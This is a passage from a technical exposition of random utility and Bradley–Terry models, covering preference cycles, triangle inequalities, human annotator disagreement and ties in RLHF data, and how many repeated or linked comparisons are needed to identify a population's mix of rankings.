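Other random utility models do break weak transitivity. Suppose that one third of readers rank three poems in the order $ABC$, one third in the order $BCA$ and one third in the order $CAB$. Then two thirds prefer $A$ to $B$ (the $ABC$ and $CAB$ readers), two thirds prefer $B$ to $C$ (the $ABC$ and $BCA$ readers), and two thirds prefer $C$ to $A$ (the $BCA$ and $CAB$ readers), although every reader has a consistent ranking. This is the Condorcet paradox.

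Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use the same three groups to show that a reward model can't represent cyclic majority preferences, because its scores would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three poems the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. If they compare $A$ with $B$ ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit puts $A$ first, $C$ second and $B$ last, even though two thirds of readers prefer $B$ to $C$.

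A single person can produce the same cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a student who offers his adviser a choice of two places for each meeting. Over many meetings she picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, which is one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, but the student suspects that she is irrational.

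Even independent noise can produce a cycle if its shape differs from option to option. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with a well-known set of dice, treating each roll as an option's utility at that moment:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| $A$ | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| $B$ | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| $C$ | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| $D$ | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

$A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$, $C$ beats $D$ and $D$ beats $A$, each with probability two thirds.

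### The triangle inequality

There is a limit to how strong a cycle can be. Take any ranking of three options and consider the statements "$A$ is above $B$", "$B$ is above $C$" and "$C$ is above $A$". They can't all be true, since $A$ would then be above itself. They can't all be false either, for the same reason in reverse. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of them true, and the average over any mixture of rankings must lie between 1 and 2:

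$$1 \le P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2$$

This is the triangle inequality. The three groups of readers give three shares of two thirds, which add up to exactly 2, the upper limit. Three shares of 70% add up to 2.1, so no random utility model can produce them, whatever the shape or correlation of its noise. The snack shares add up to $0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81$, which is allowed.

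Choices can also violate the triangle inequality when the majorities form a clear ranking. In the story about the adviser, a second professor picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. The sum is $0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1$, which exceeds the limit of 2. If he ranks the alumni center below the library on only 10% of days, and the library below the coffee shop on only 10% of days, he must rank the alumni center above the coffee shop on at least 80% of days, but he picks it only 70% of the time. So no mixture of rankings can produce his choices, although one can produce the adviser's apparently irrational choices.

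The argument holds only if the same mixture of rankings produces all three comparisons. If the people who judge $A$ against $B$ have different tastes from the people who judge $B$ against $C$, the sum can exceed 2 even though everyone has a fixed ranking. Si gives the example of price-sensitive shoppers, who go to discount stores and so face different choices from other people. Assigning questions to people at random avoids this problem.

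### More than five options

For up to five options, some mixture of rankings produces the observed shares if and only if every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequalities. With six or more options, the shares can satisfy all of these inequalities even when no mixture of rankings produces them.

Suppose there is one funny poem and one sad poem on each of three subjects. Everyone prefers each funny poem to the sad poems on the other two subjects. All other pairs split readers evenly, including the funny and sad poems on the same subject. These choices satisfy the triangle inequality for every set of three poems, but no random utility model can produce them. If a reader ranked the sad poem above the funny one on two of the subjects, say love and death, she would have to rank sad love above funny love, funny love above sad death, sad death above funny death, and funny death above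 sad love, which is circular. Any ranking can therefore put the sad poem first on at most one subject, so the three shares of readers who prefer the sad poem can add up to at most 100%. Here each share is 50%, which adds up to 150%.

A list of choice probabilities, one for each pair of options, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pair. Each ranking is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the mixtures of rankings fill the solid that has those points as its corners, called the linear ordering polytope. Each flat face of this solid corresponds to an inequality that the probabilities must satisfy. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) reports that the complete list of inequalities was known only for up to seven options. With eight, there are 40,320 rankings and at least 488,602,996 faces.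 *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) says that a manageable list for any number of options still seems out of reach, because a closely related problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently as the number of options grows.

An analyst can test a particular set of probabilities without the full list. Davis-Stober and colleagues replace the polytope with a network in which every route from start to finish represents a ranking. If each step adds one option to those already placed, the network for eight options has 1,024 steps in total. The analyst checks whether people can be divided among the routes in a way that reproduces the observed shares.

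The larger polytopes also show that a utility scale with a link function isn't always a random utility model. Si constructs a case with seven options in a row. People split almost evenly between options one or two places apart, but almost always choose the earlier of two options three or more places apart. These choices satisfy strong transitivity, and a utility scale with a suitably shaped link function fits them, but no mixture of rankings does. With six or fewer options, strong transitivity guarantees that some mixture fits.

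### Experiments with gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to get people to make cyclic choices. He used five gambles, ranging from gamble $a$, which paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, to gamble $e$, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the odds only as the shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected that some people would ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the higher payoff, but would take the better odds when the gambles were far apart. He tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed this tendency. Each of them then chose 20 times between every pair of gambles over five weeks.

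One of the eight participants chose $a$ over $b$ 75% of the time, $b$ over $c$ 85%, $c$ over $d$ 80% and $d$ over $e$ 85%, but chose $a$ over $e$ only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five of them.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that breaking weak transitivity doesn't prove that someone's preferences are intransitive, as the adviser's choices show. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which corrected Tversky's test and found only one significant violation. Their own reanalysis tests the 20 triangle inequalities for five options. The student just described breaks six of them, and the choice proportions in his worst triples add up to 2.15. But with 20 choices per pair, such a sum has a standard error of about 0.17, and the joint test gives a p-value of 0.34.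 Only one of the eight students violates the inequalities significantly.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois students, without preselecting them. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five. One set used Tversky's payoffs adjusted for inflation, one had gambles of equal expected value, and one offered prizes such as movie rentals and coffees. Of the 54 tests, two showed significant violations at the 5% level, in line with the two or three expected by chance. However, both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01. Two false positives that strong would rarely come from one student by chance, so this student may be a real exception.

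The number of violations a test finds also depends on how well it can detect them. In simulations, Regenwetter and colleagues' test rejected the mixture model 77% of the time when they drew the true probabilities at random from outside the polytope, but many such points are far outside it. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 70% of the time each. With 20 choices per pair, even a test of that triple alone would detect the violation only about one time in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 400 choices per pair. The experiments are good evidence against strong, common cycles in choices between gambles like these, but weak evidence against mild ones.

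Other gambles may produce more cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around the same paradox as the dice above, where a person who always picked the die more likely to roll higher would choose $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$, $C$ over $D$ and $D$ over $A$. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice over their lotteries, even after allowing for explanations that combine transitive preferences with randomness. So the case for transitivity from Tversky's gambles doesn't extend to every set of options, and people may well follow rules that produce cycles over some of them.

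### Differences between people

Many experiments collect only a few answers from each person, so researchers pool them. Si tests whether the pooled shares could be an average over people with different tastes, each of whom may waver but satisfies strong transitivity. For up to six options, such populations can produce exactly the same shares as mixtures of fixed rankings can. The test measures the distance from the observed shares to the nearest shares that such a population could produce, then checks whether sampling error could explain it. The test allows one person's repeated answers to be independent, identical or anything in between, so it assumes less than Regenwetter and colleagues' method, which requires every answer to be an independent draw.

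Si applied the test to the snack experiment and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. The pooled choices broke strong transitivity in both, and differences between people were enough to explain them. That explanation accounted for more of the real data than unequal difficulty of comparison did, while also excluding more randomly generated patterns. For the three snacks, this population reproduces the shares exactly, without anyone wavering:

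| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

These three shares could plausibly arise because most people simply prefer either chocolate to fruit or fruit to chocolate, and most prefer KitKat among the chocolates. A single utility scale shared by everyone also fits the shares if some pairs are harder to compare than others.

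### How much a pass is worth

Choices that pass the triangle test are compatible with at least one mixture of rankings, and usually with many. With three options, the test is easy to pass, since three choice probabilities picked uniformly at random would pass it two thirds of the time.

A pass also doesn't show that anyone has a ranking. Someone who flips a coin for every comparison chooses each option half the time, so the sum is 1.5, well inside the limits. Yet if she judges all three pairs once, her answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. The shares for separate pairs don't show these cycles, because they don't record which answers came together. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, draws attention to the assumption that a person draws a new ranking from the mixture for each choice. Someone who does this sometimes gives cyclic answers, while someone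 who keeps one ranking for a whole session never does within that session.

The test can miss how a person actually reasons. One of Tversky's students said in an interview afterwards that he took the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles, because they differed so little, and the better odds between distant ones. This rule leads to a cycle if followed strictly. His choices break two of the triangle inequalities, but not significantly ($p = 0.25$), so they count as consistent with a mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they prefer the transitive account because it is simpler and rules out more patterns of choice.

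### Cycles in judgements of chatbot answers

Annotators could disagree about chatbot answers in the same circular way as the three groups of readers. Xiao and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, with just three annotators, the probability of a majority cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This can't hold for every set of annotators, since three people who always agree never produce a cycle. Typical training data can't show how often real annotators produce one, because the comparisons rarely form loops.

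Suppose a developer collects all three comparisons among three answers to the same prompt, once each. Ordinary noise produces some cycles, so counting them is misleading without a benchmark. If a different annotator judges each pair, and Bradley–Terry is exactly true with a gap of one point between successive answers, about 13% of such triples are cycles. If the three answers are equally good, 25% of triples are cycles.

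In fact 25% is the most that Bradley–Terry allows. Write $p$, $q$ and $r$ for the probabilities of $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$. The product rule makes the two possible cycles equally likely:

$$pqr = (1-p)(1-q)(1-r)$$

Multiplying the two sides together gives $p(1-p) \times q(1-q) \times r(1-r)$, which is at most $1/64$, so each of the two cycles has a probability of at most $1/8$, and together they have a probability of at most 25%. For random utility models in general, the triangle inequality gives a higher combined limit of one third, which the three groups of readers reach. A cycle rate reliably above 25% would refute Bradley–Terry, and one reliably above 33% would refute every random utility model. Both limits assume that annotators are assigned to pairs at random and judge independently. A lower rate is equally consistent with noise and disagreement. Telling them apart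 requires many judgements of the same three answers, or one annotator who judges all three pairs.

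## What an even split on one pair can mean

Wavering readers and firmly divided readers can produce the same choice share, and a form that forces a choice adds a third possibility. Suppose thousands of readers each compare the couplets with the looser poem once, and they split evenly. Any of these populations would produce that result:

- Every reader wavers, and is equally likely to favour either poem on a given day.
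- Half the readers firmly prefer the couplets, and half firmly prefer the looser poem.
- No reader prefers either poem, but the form has only two buttons, so everyone presses one at random.

A developer would want to treat these cases differently. If everyone wavers, she can average out the disagreement as noise. If readers are firmly divided, she should train the chatbot to suit its poems to the reader. If nobody has a preference, she needs to ask a better question or accept that either poem will do. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that unlinked forced choices can't distinguish these cases.

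### What the split determines

In their model, a person's response to a pair is +1 if she prefers the couplets at that moment, −1 if she prefers the looser poem, and 0 if she has no strict preference. When the form forces a choice, a fair coin replaces the 0. Write $m$ for a person's average response and $a$ for the probability that she has no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

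- $\mu$, the average direction, is the average of $m$ over people. It is 0 for an even split and 0.46 if 73% choose the couplets.
- $\tau$, the lasting disagreement, is the variance of $m$ between people. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if half the people firmly hold each view.
- $\alpha$, the share without a strict preference, is the average of $a$.

The share choosing the couplets is $(1+\mu)/2$, so unlimited unlinked choices identify $\mu$. They leave the other two quantities free to lie anywhere in the region

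$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

The limits follow from the fact that a person who lacks a preference with probability $a$ can lean by at most $1-a$ in either direction, so $|m| \le 1-a$. Averaging this over people gives the limit on $\alpha$. Since $m$ lies between −1 and 1, $m^2$ is no larger than $|m|$, so the average of $m^2$ is at most $1-\alpha$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ from that average gives the variance, which yields the limit on $\tau$. Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for every point in the region, so nobody can tighten the limits without further data or assumptions.

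For an even split, the region is a triangle with the three populations above at its corners, and a real population could be anywhere inside it. A lopsided result also fits many different populations. If 73% choose the couplets, as many as 54% of readers may have no preference at all. The other 46% would all favour the couplets, and half of those with no preference would choose them by chance, adding the remaining 27 points. If two populations have the same $\mu$, any test for telling them apart that uses only unlinked choices will be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

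### Asking the same person twice

Repeated answers show how much of the disagreement is lasting. If each forced choice is coded as +1 or −1, the product of two answers is 1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The probability of disagreement is therefore (1 − average product) / 2.

Two randomly chosen people answer independently, which makes the average product of their answers $\mu^2$. For two answers from one person it is $m^2$, provided that her answers are independent of each other. Averaged over people, this is $\mu^2 + \tau$, by the definition of a variance. Therefore

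$$D_{\text{between}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose two people disagree about a pair of poems 35% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time. The difference is 0.15, and doubling it gives a $\tau$ of 0.30. A 35% disagreement rate between people implies a split of about 77 to 23. Under an even split, two people disagree 50% of the time, so $\tau$ would also be 0.30 if one person's two answers differed 35% of the time.

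That number is only a variance, and different populations can share it. In the evenly split case, perhaps 15% of readers firmly prefer each poem and the other 70% waver. Or perhaps nobody is firm, and half the readers pick the couplets 77% of the time while the other half pick them 23% of the time. (Nor do repeats on one pair reveal how a reader's preference there goes with her preferences among other options.)

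Repeats also can't separate people who waver from people who have no preference, since both groups contradict themselves half the time. A third button can. If the form lets people answer "no preference", the share who press it is $\alpha$. Together the two changes distinguish all three populations:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person's answers disagree | Press "no preference" when offered |
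|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm halves | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first two columns are for forced choices.

Saravanan and colleagues checked this in simulations with three kinds of question, one for each response the developer might make. A rule using only unlinked choices did little better than guessing. Adding repeats let it identify lasting disagreement, and adding the third button let it identify missing preferences, but it needed both to identify all three kinds. The researchers generated the data from their own model, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about how people answer.

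### When people don't answer as the model assumes

The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know her tendencies, which fails if she remembers her first answer and repeats it. Suppose everyone wavers, but 40% of readers repeat their first answer from memory. Only 30% of readers then give different answers the two times, so $\tau$ appears to be 0.40 although no lasting disagreement exists. Memory is probably a bigger problem for striking questions, such as moral dilemmas, than for two similar poems. A longer delay helps, but it gives people more time to change their minds, and the formula counts a change of mind as wavering.

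Layout can mislead in the same way. A reader who always picks the poem on the left seems to have a firm preference if the form keeps the order the same, and seems to contradict herself every time if it reverses the order. If the form randomizes the order each time, she seems to waver between the poems, which is closer to the truth.

The model also assumes that people without a preference choose evenly. Suppose 30% of readers prefer the longer of two poems, 30% prefer the shorter, and the remaining 40% have no preference but pick the longer one three times out of four. The longer poem then wins 60% of the choices, although equal numbers of readers prefer each poem. An analyst who doesn't know how people break ties can't tell from forced choices even which way preferences lean on average. And if some people always break ties toward the longer poem while others always pick the shorter one, repeating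 the comparison will make their habits look like lasting disagreement.

Even a correct value of $\tau$ doesn't explain why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that disagreement in preference data often comes from underspecified tasks, differences in response style, or refusals. If a request for a goldfish poem doesn't specify whether the poem is for a child, two readers who assume different audiences may disagree every time, then agree once someone tells them who it's for. The third button is also ambiguous, because it combines two different answers, "these are equally good" and "I can't compare these." Counting them separately would require separate buttons.

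### How often judges of AI answers agree

*HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well language models follow instructions, had four people judge each pair of responses. When the researchers compared each person with the others, agreement averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

Data on people judging the same pair twice are rarer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" answers were less stable, and the researchers used only the "much better" answers to test their models.

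People disagree with each other 33% of the time and with themselves 32% of the time, but these figures don't give a fair estimate of $\tau$ because they come from different people judging different material. Subtracting them would put $\tau$ at 0.02 and suggest that almost all disagreement is wavering. The repeat study also offered "about the same" as an answer, so some of its 32% may be moves to that option, and with 75 comparisons the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points. A fair estimate needs both rates from the same people and questions, but it doesn't need many answers to each question, because the identity also holds for averages. If one person judges each pair twice and another judges it once, a large set of pairs gives the average $\tau$. For a single pair, about 1,000 people would have to answer twice to estimate $\tau$ to within 0.05 in the 35% and 20% example, even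 if the analyst already knew the 35% exactly.

Consistency also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality, and a one-point change on such a scale would often reverse a preference.

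People often decline to choose between two options when they are allowed to. Annotators in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) marked 39 of 96 comparisons as equally good. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports ties in 29.4% of a set of human-judged conversations from the voting site Chatbot Arena. In *HREF*, the tie rate was only 4.9%. How often people have no preference evidently varies a great deal with the material, and probably with the instructions too.

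When people have to choose one of two options, ties can account for much of their apparent disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), pairs of people compared research ideas written by AI systems. The two people gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and picked opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one person chose an idea and the other called a tie. If the form had not allowed ties and people had chosen at random instead, half of that 46% would have become disagreements, bringing the total to at least 33%, about the same as in *HREF*.

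### Models that include ties

Bradley–Terry has no place for a tie, and statisticians have extended it in two main ways, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set side by side. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge can't perceive a small difference. She reports a preference only when the difference, noise included, exceeds a threshold $t$:

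$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B - t), \qquad P(B \text{ over } A) = \sigma(u_B - u_A - t)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's 1970 model instead keeps Luce's rule that the odds of $A$ over $B$ equal $e^{u_A-u_B}$, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good options tie half the time. With a utility gap of 1, Rao and Kupper's model gives the better option a 48% chance of winning, the worse one 11%, and a tie 42%. Davidson's model gives 39%, 14% and 47%.

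Both models treat a tie as evidence that two utilities are close, so they predict the most ties where people split evenly. That is right when readers see little difference between two poems, but wrong when half firmly prefer one poem and half firmly prefer the other, because those readers would almost never call a tie. An even split with few ties is therefore a sign that one shared utility scale doesn't fit. Neither model can represent a reader who sees a large difference between two poems and can't say which is better.

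Developers often throw tied pairs away. Chen and colleagues tested ways of keeping them in translation and summarisation. Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO, with one response labelled the winner, made the trained models worse. Performance didn't drop when the same pairs were labelled as ties and used in versions of DPO built on the two tie models, and the trained models stayed closer to the starting model. The ties were artificial, since the researchers picked pairs whose automatic scores were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues built a similar method on Rao and Kupper's threshold, and it generally beat DPO on Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, even when the training data contained no ties. On one test of conversation, Mistral scored highest without ties in the data. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the threshold itself, which requires a wider gap between winner and loser.

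### How many repeats a ranking needs

Two answers per person identify the lasting disagreement, but a developer may want to know which option has the higher average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many answers that takes. They assume that each person follows Bradley–Terry with their own utilities, that everyone's noise has the same known width, and that a person's repeated answers are independent.

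An even split can hide an average preference in either direction. Suppose a quarter of readers pick the couplets 95% of the time and the rest pick them 35% of the time. The overall share is 50%, but the average utility gap is 0.27 in favour of the couplets, because the first group's gap of 2.9 outweighs the others' mild preference for the looser poem. If the two poems are swapped throughout, the share is still 50%, but the average gap favours the looser poem by the same amount. A second answer from everyone doesn't distinguish the two populations, since $\tau$ is 0.27 in both. A third answer does, because 24.7% of readers in the first population pick the couplets all three times, compared with 20.6% in the second.

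In general, with $d$ answers per person, an analyst learns only the first $d$ moments of the distribution of choice probabilities (the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^d$). Two populations can match on all of these and still have average utility gaps of opposite sign, but the largest possible size of these gaps shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that if $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters, the number of answers per person must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and that this many is sufficient with enough people.

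The obvious method is to estimate each person's gap, limit the estimate to the range that utilities allow, and average over people. This does much worse because someone whose true gap is at the top of the range can be underestimated but never overestimated, and removing the resulting bias takes at least on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats. A better estimate for a person who picks $A$ in $w$ of $d$ comparisons is $H_w - H_{d-w}$, where $H_w = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1w$ and $H_0 = 0$. It stays finite even if she picks $A$ every time, and its bias falls exponentially with $d$. Another method chooses at random how many answers to use from each person and gives the later ones extra weight. It still needs a long series of answers from a few people, but in simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average.

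Existing data fall short of even these modest numbers. Aiyer and Shao's methods need repeated votes from the same person on the same task, but they note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

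## Recovering the mix of preferences in a population from pairs and from triples

Repeated answers on one pair of poems show how much readers firmly disagree about that pair, but they don't show which preferences go together. A developer who wants to match poems to readers needs to know whether people who like the couplets also like other rhyming poems. She needs the mix, meaning the share of readers who hold each complete ranking of the poems.

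### Two populations with the same pairwise shares

Suppose each reader has a fixed ranking of three poems about goldfish: $A$ in strict couplets, $B$ with loose rhymes and $C$ in free verse. In an opposed population, half the readers like rhyme and rank the poems $ABC$, and half dislike it and rank them $CBA$. In an evenly mixed population, each of the six possible rankings belongs to a sixth of the readers.

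Readers split 50–50 on every pair in both populations, so unlimited unlinked comparisons would look exactly the same. Yet the loosely rhymed poem is nobody's favourite in the opposed population and the favourite of a third of readers in the evenly mixed one. Two other kinds of question bring out the difference:

| Question | Opposed population | Evenly mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| One unlinked pair: share choosing $A$ over $B$ | 50% | 50% |
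| Best-of-three: share choosing $B$ | 0% | 33% |
| Two linked pairs: share choosing $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ | 50% | 17% |

The last row uses only pairwise comparisons, so the problem comes from not linking each person's answers across pairs, rather than from using pairs. In the opposed population, everyone who picks $A$ over $B$ also picks $B$ over $C$, but in the evenly mixed population, only a third of those who pick $A$ over $B$ do.

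With three options, we can find the share of people who hold each ranking by asking each person two questions and recording the answers together. A reader ranks three poems $ABC$ exactly when she picks $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$, so the share of readers who give both answers is the share with that ranking. The shares for the other five rankings can be found the same way, provided that different readers get different pairs of questions. With $n$ options, finding the share with a given ranking takes $n-1$ answers from each reader.

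Linked pairs and best-of-three choices aren't interchangeable, though. Suppose each reader draws a new ranking from the mix every time she answers. Her two answers are then independent, so in both populations 25% of readers choose $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$. A best-of-three answer uses only one draw, so the shares for $B$ remain 0% and 33%. For the same reason, best-of-three answers can't show whether a mix of rankings reflects lasting differences between readers or each reader's changing moods.

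### Counting the unknowns

Three options have six rankings, whose shares add up to 100%, so five of the shares are free. The three pairs supply three numbers, and a best-of-three question adds two more, which is just enough. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use an identity that recovers each ranking's share:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \text{ over } C) - P(B \text{ best of } A, B, C)$$

$B$ beats $C$ in the rankings $ABC$, $BAC$ and $BCA$, and comes first in the last two. Subtracting the share of people who rank $B$ first from the share who prefer $B$ to $C$ therefore gives the share with the ranking $ABC$. This share is $50\% - 0\% = 50\%$ in the opposed population and $50\% - 33\% = 17\%$ in the evenly mixed one.

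With more options, unlinked answers fall behind:

| Options | Free ranking shares | Numbers from pairs | From pairs and best-of-three | From every menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 14 | 17 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 | 30 | 49 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 45 | 285 | 4,097 |

With four or more options, even the choices from every possible menu can't determine the mix of preferences. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits this general point to the theorist Peter Fishburn, who is also credited with the usual four-option example. In one population, half the people rank the options 1234 from best to worst, and half rank them 2143. In another, half rank them 1243 and half rank them 2134. In both populations, if a menu offers options 1 and 2, people split evenly between them, and if it offers just one of them, everyone picks it. If a menu offers only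 3 and 4, people again split evenly. Every menu therefore produces the same shares in both populations, and even full rankings of any three options would match.

The populations differ in whether people who prefer 1 to 2 also prefer 3 to 4. Asking each person about both pairs is therefore enough to distinguish the populations. In this case, choices from menus of three or four options can't distinguish them if the choices aren't linked by person.

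### What choices from every menu determine

Block and Marschak, who showed that random utilities and random rankings produce the same choices, also worked out what the menus do reveal. Write $P(3;\{3,4\})$ for the probability of choosing option 3 from a menu of 3 and 4, and consider

$$P(3;\{3,4\}) - P(3;\{1,3,4\}) - P(3;\{2,3,4\}) + P(3;\{1,2,3,4\})$$

The expression gives the share of people who rank 3 third, below 1 and 2 in either order. It starts with everyone who prefers 3 to 4, subtracts those who also prefer 3 to 1 and those who also prefer 3 to 2, and then adds back those subtracted twice. The share is 50% in both of Fishburn's populations.

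A share of people can't be negative, so every expression of this kind must be at least zero if a random utility model is true. Suppose 30% of readers choose $B$ over $C$, but 40% choose $B$ when $A$ is also available. The share who rank the poems $ABC$ would have to be $-10\%$, so no mix of rankings can produce these choices. The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the converse also holds, so if none of the expressions is negative, some mix of rankings fits the choices from every menu. This gives a complete test that is much shorter than the one for pairs alone. Eight options have 1,024 expressions to check, while the polytope for pairs has hundreds of millions of faces.

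These expressions correspond to the steps of the network described earlier, in which each route is a ranking built one option at a time. Choices from every menu determine how many people take each step, but not which steps each person combines into a route. In Fishburn's example, everyone passes through the point where 1 and 2 have both been placed. Half the people placed 1 first and half placed 2 first, and from there half place 3 next and half place 4. The counts don't show how many of those who placed 1 first placed 3 next. Four options have six such points, one for each possible top two, and these account for all six of the missing numbers ($23 - 17$).

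Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, proves that, in general, linked answers remove the ambiguity: only one mix of preferences fits if an analyst knows how often people make each combination of choices across any number of menus. Lin also explains that separate menus are enough when the options are lotteries and people maximise expected utility, meaning that they value a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. Suppose a person chooses a plan that names one option from each of two pairs, and a coin toss then decides which of the two options she receives. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the plan that contains her favourite from each pair, so this single choice reveals two linked answers.

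Whether choices reveal a unique mix of preferences can depend on how people treat risk. Lin constructs a population in which nobody maximises expected utility, but whose choices from every menu match those of a population in which everyone does. The mix is unique under some other theories of risk, and *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* proves this for one in which people dislike disappointment.

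### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Another way to handle having more unknowns than data is to assume Luce's choice axiom, under which the other options on the menu don't affect the ratio of $A$'s chances of being chosen to $B$'s. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. It reduces the unknowns for $n$ options to $n-1$ utility differences, which can be recovered from pairwise choices and then used to calculate the share of the population with each ranking.

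The assumption assigns the three poems equal utility and predicts that a third of readers choose $B$ from the full menu. This is right for the evenly mixed population but badly wrong for the opposed one, in which nobody chooses $B$. Debreu's buses are an intermediate case, where the assumption predicts that a third of riders, instead of half, take the blue bus.

The pairwise data on the buses couldn't reveal this mistake, because the assumption concerns what happens when a menu grows, and every menu in the data has two options. Pairs can sometimes refute the assumption indirectly. If it holds for a menu of three, the odds for the three pairs must multiply to 1 around the cycle, but for the snack choices they multiply to 4.6. Odds that do multiply to 1, like those for the buses, are no evidence that the assumption holds on larger menus. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Benson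 and colleagues that found violations in many datasets.

### Opposite tastes

A population can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives even when each member satisfies it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies people who each follow Luce's rule but weigh the features of an answer differently. A person's utility for an answer is $\beta \cdot \psi$, where $\psi$ lists the answer's features and $\beta$ lists how much she cares about each. Economists call this a random-coefficient logit model. The aim is to find how $\beta$ varies across the population.

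Suppose the three poems have rhyme scores of 1, 0 and −1, and half the readers have a taste for rhyme of $\beta = 2$ while the other half have $\beta = -2$. The two groups cancel out, so every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent to rhyme ($\beta = 0$). Chidambaram and colleagues use such cancellation to prove that one pairwise answer per person can't identify the distribution of tastes. Uneven splits are ambiguous too, because the shares depend only on how much more common each taste is than its exact opposite. If 60% of readers have $\beta = 1$ and 40% have $\beta = -1$, every pair gets the same shares as when 20% have $\beta = 1$ and 80% are indifferent.

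Best-of-three choices don't cancel in this way. A reader with taste $\beta$ chooses the middle poem with probability

$$\frac{1}{e^{\beta} + 1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 12% for both $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = -2$, and 33% for $\beta = 0$. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem of Fox and colleagues that covers the general case. With unlimited people who each give one best-of-three answer, only one distribution of tastes fits the data, under conditions discussed below.

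A power series shows where the extra information comes from. Let $v$ be the difference in rhyme between neighbouring poems. For small $v$,

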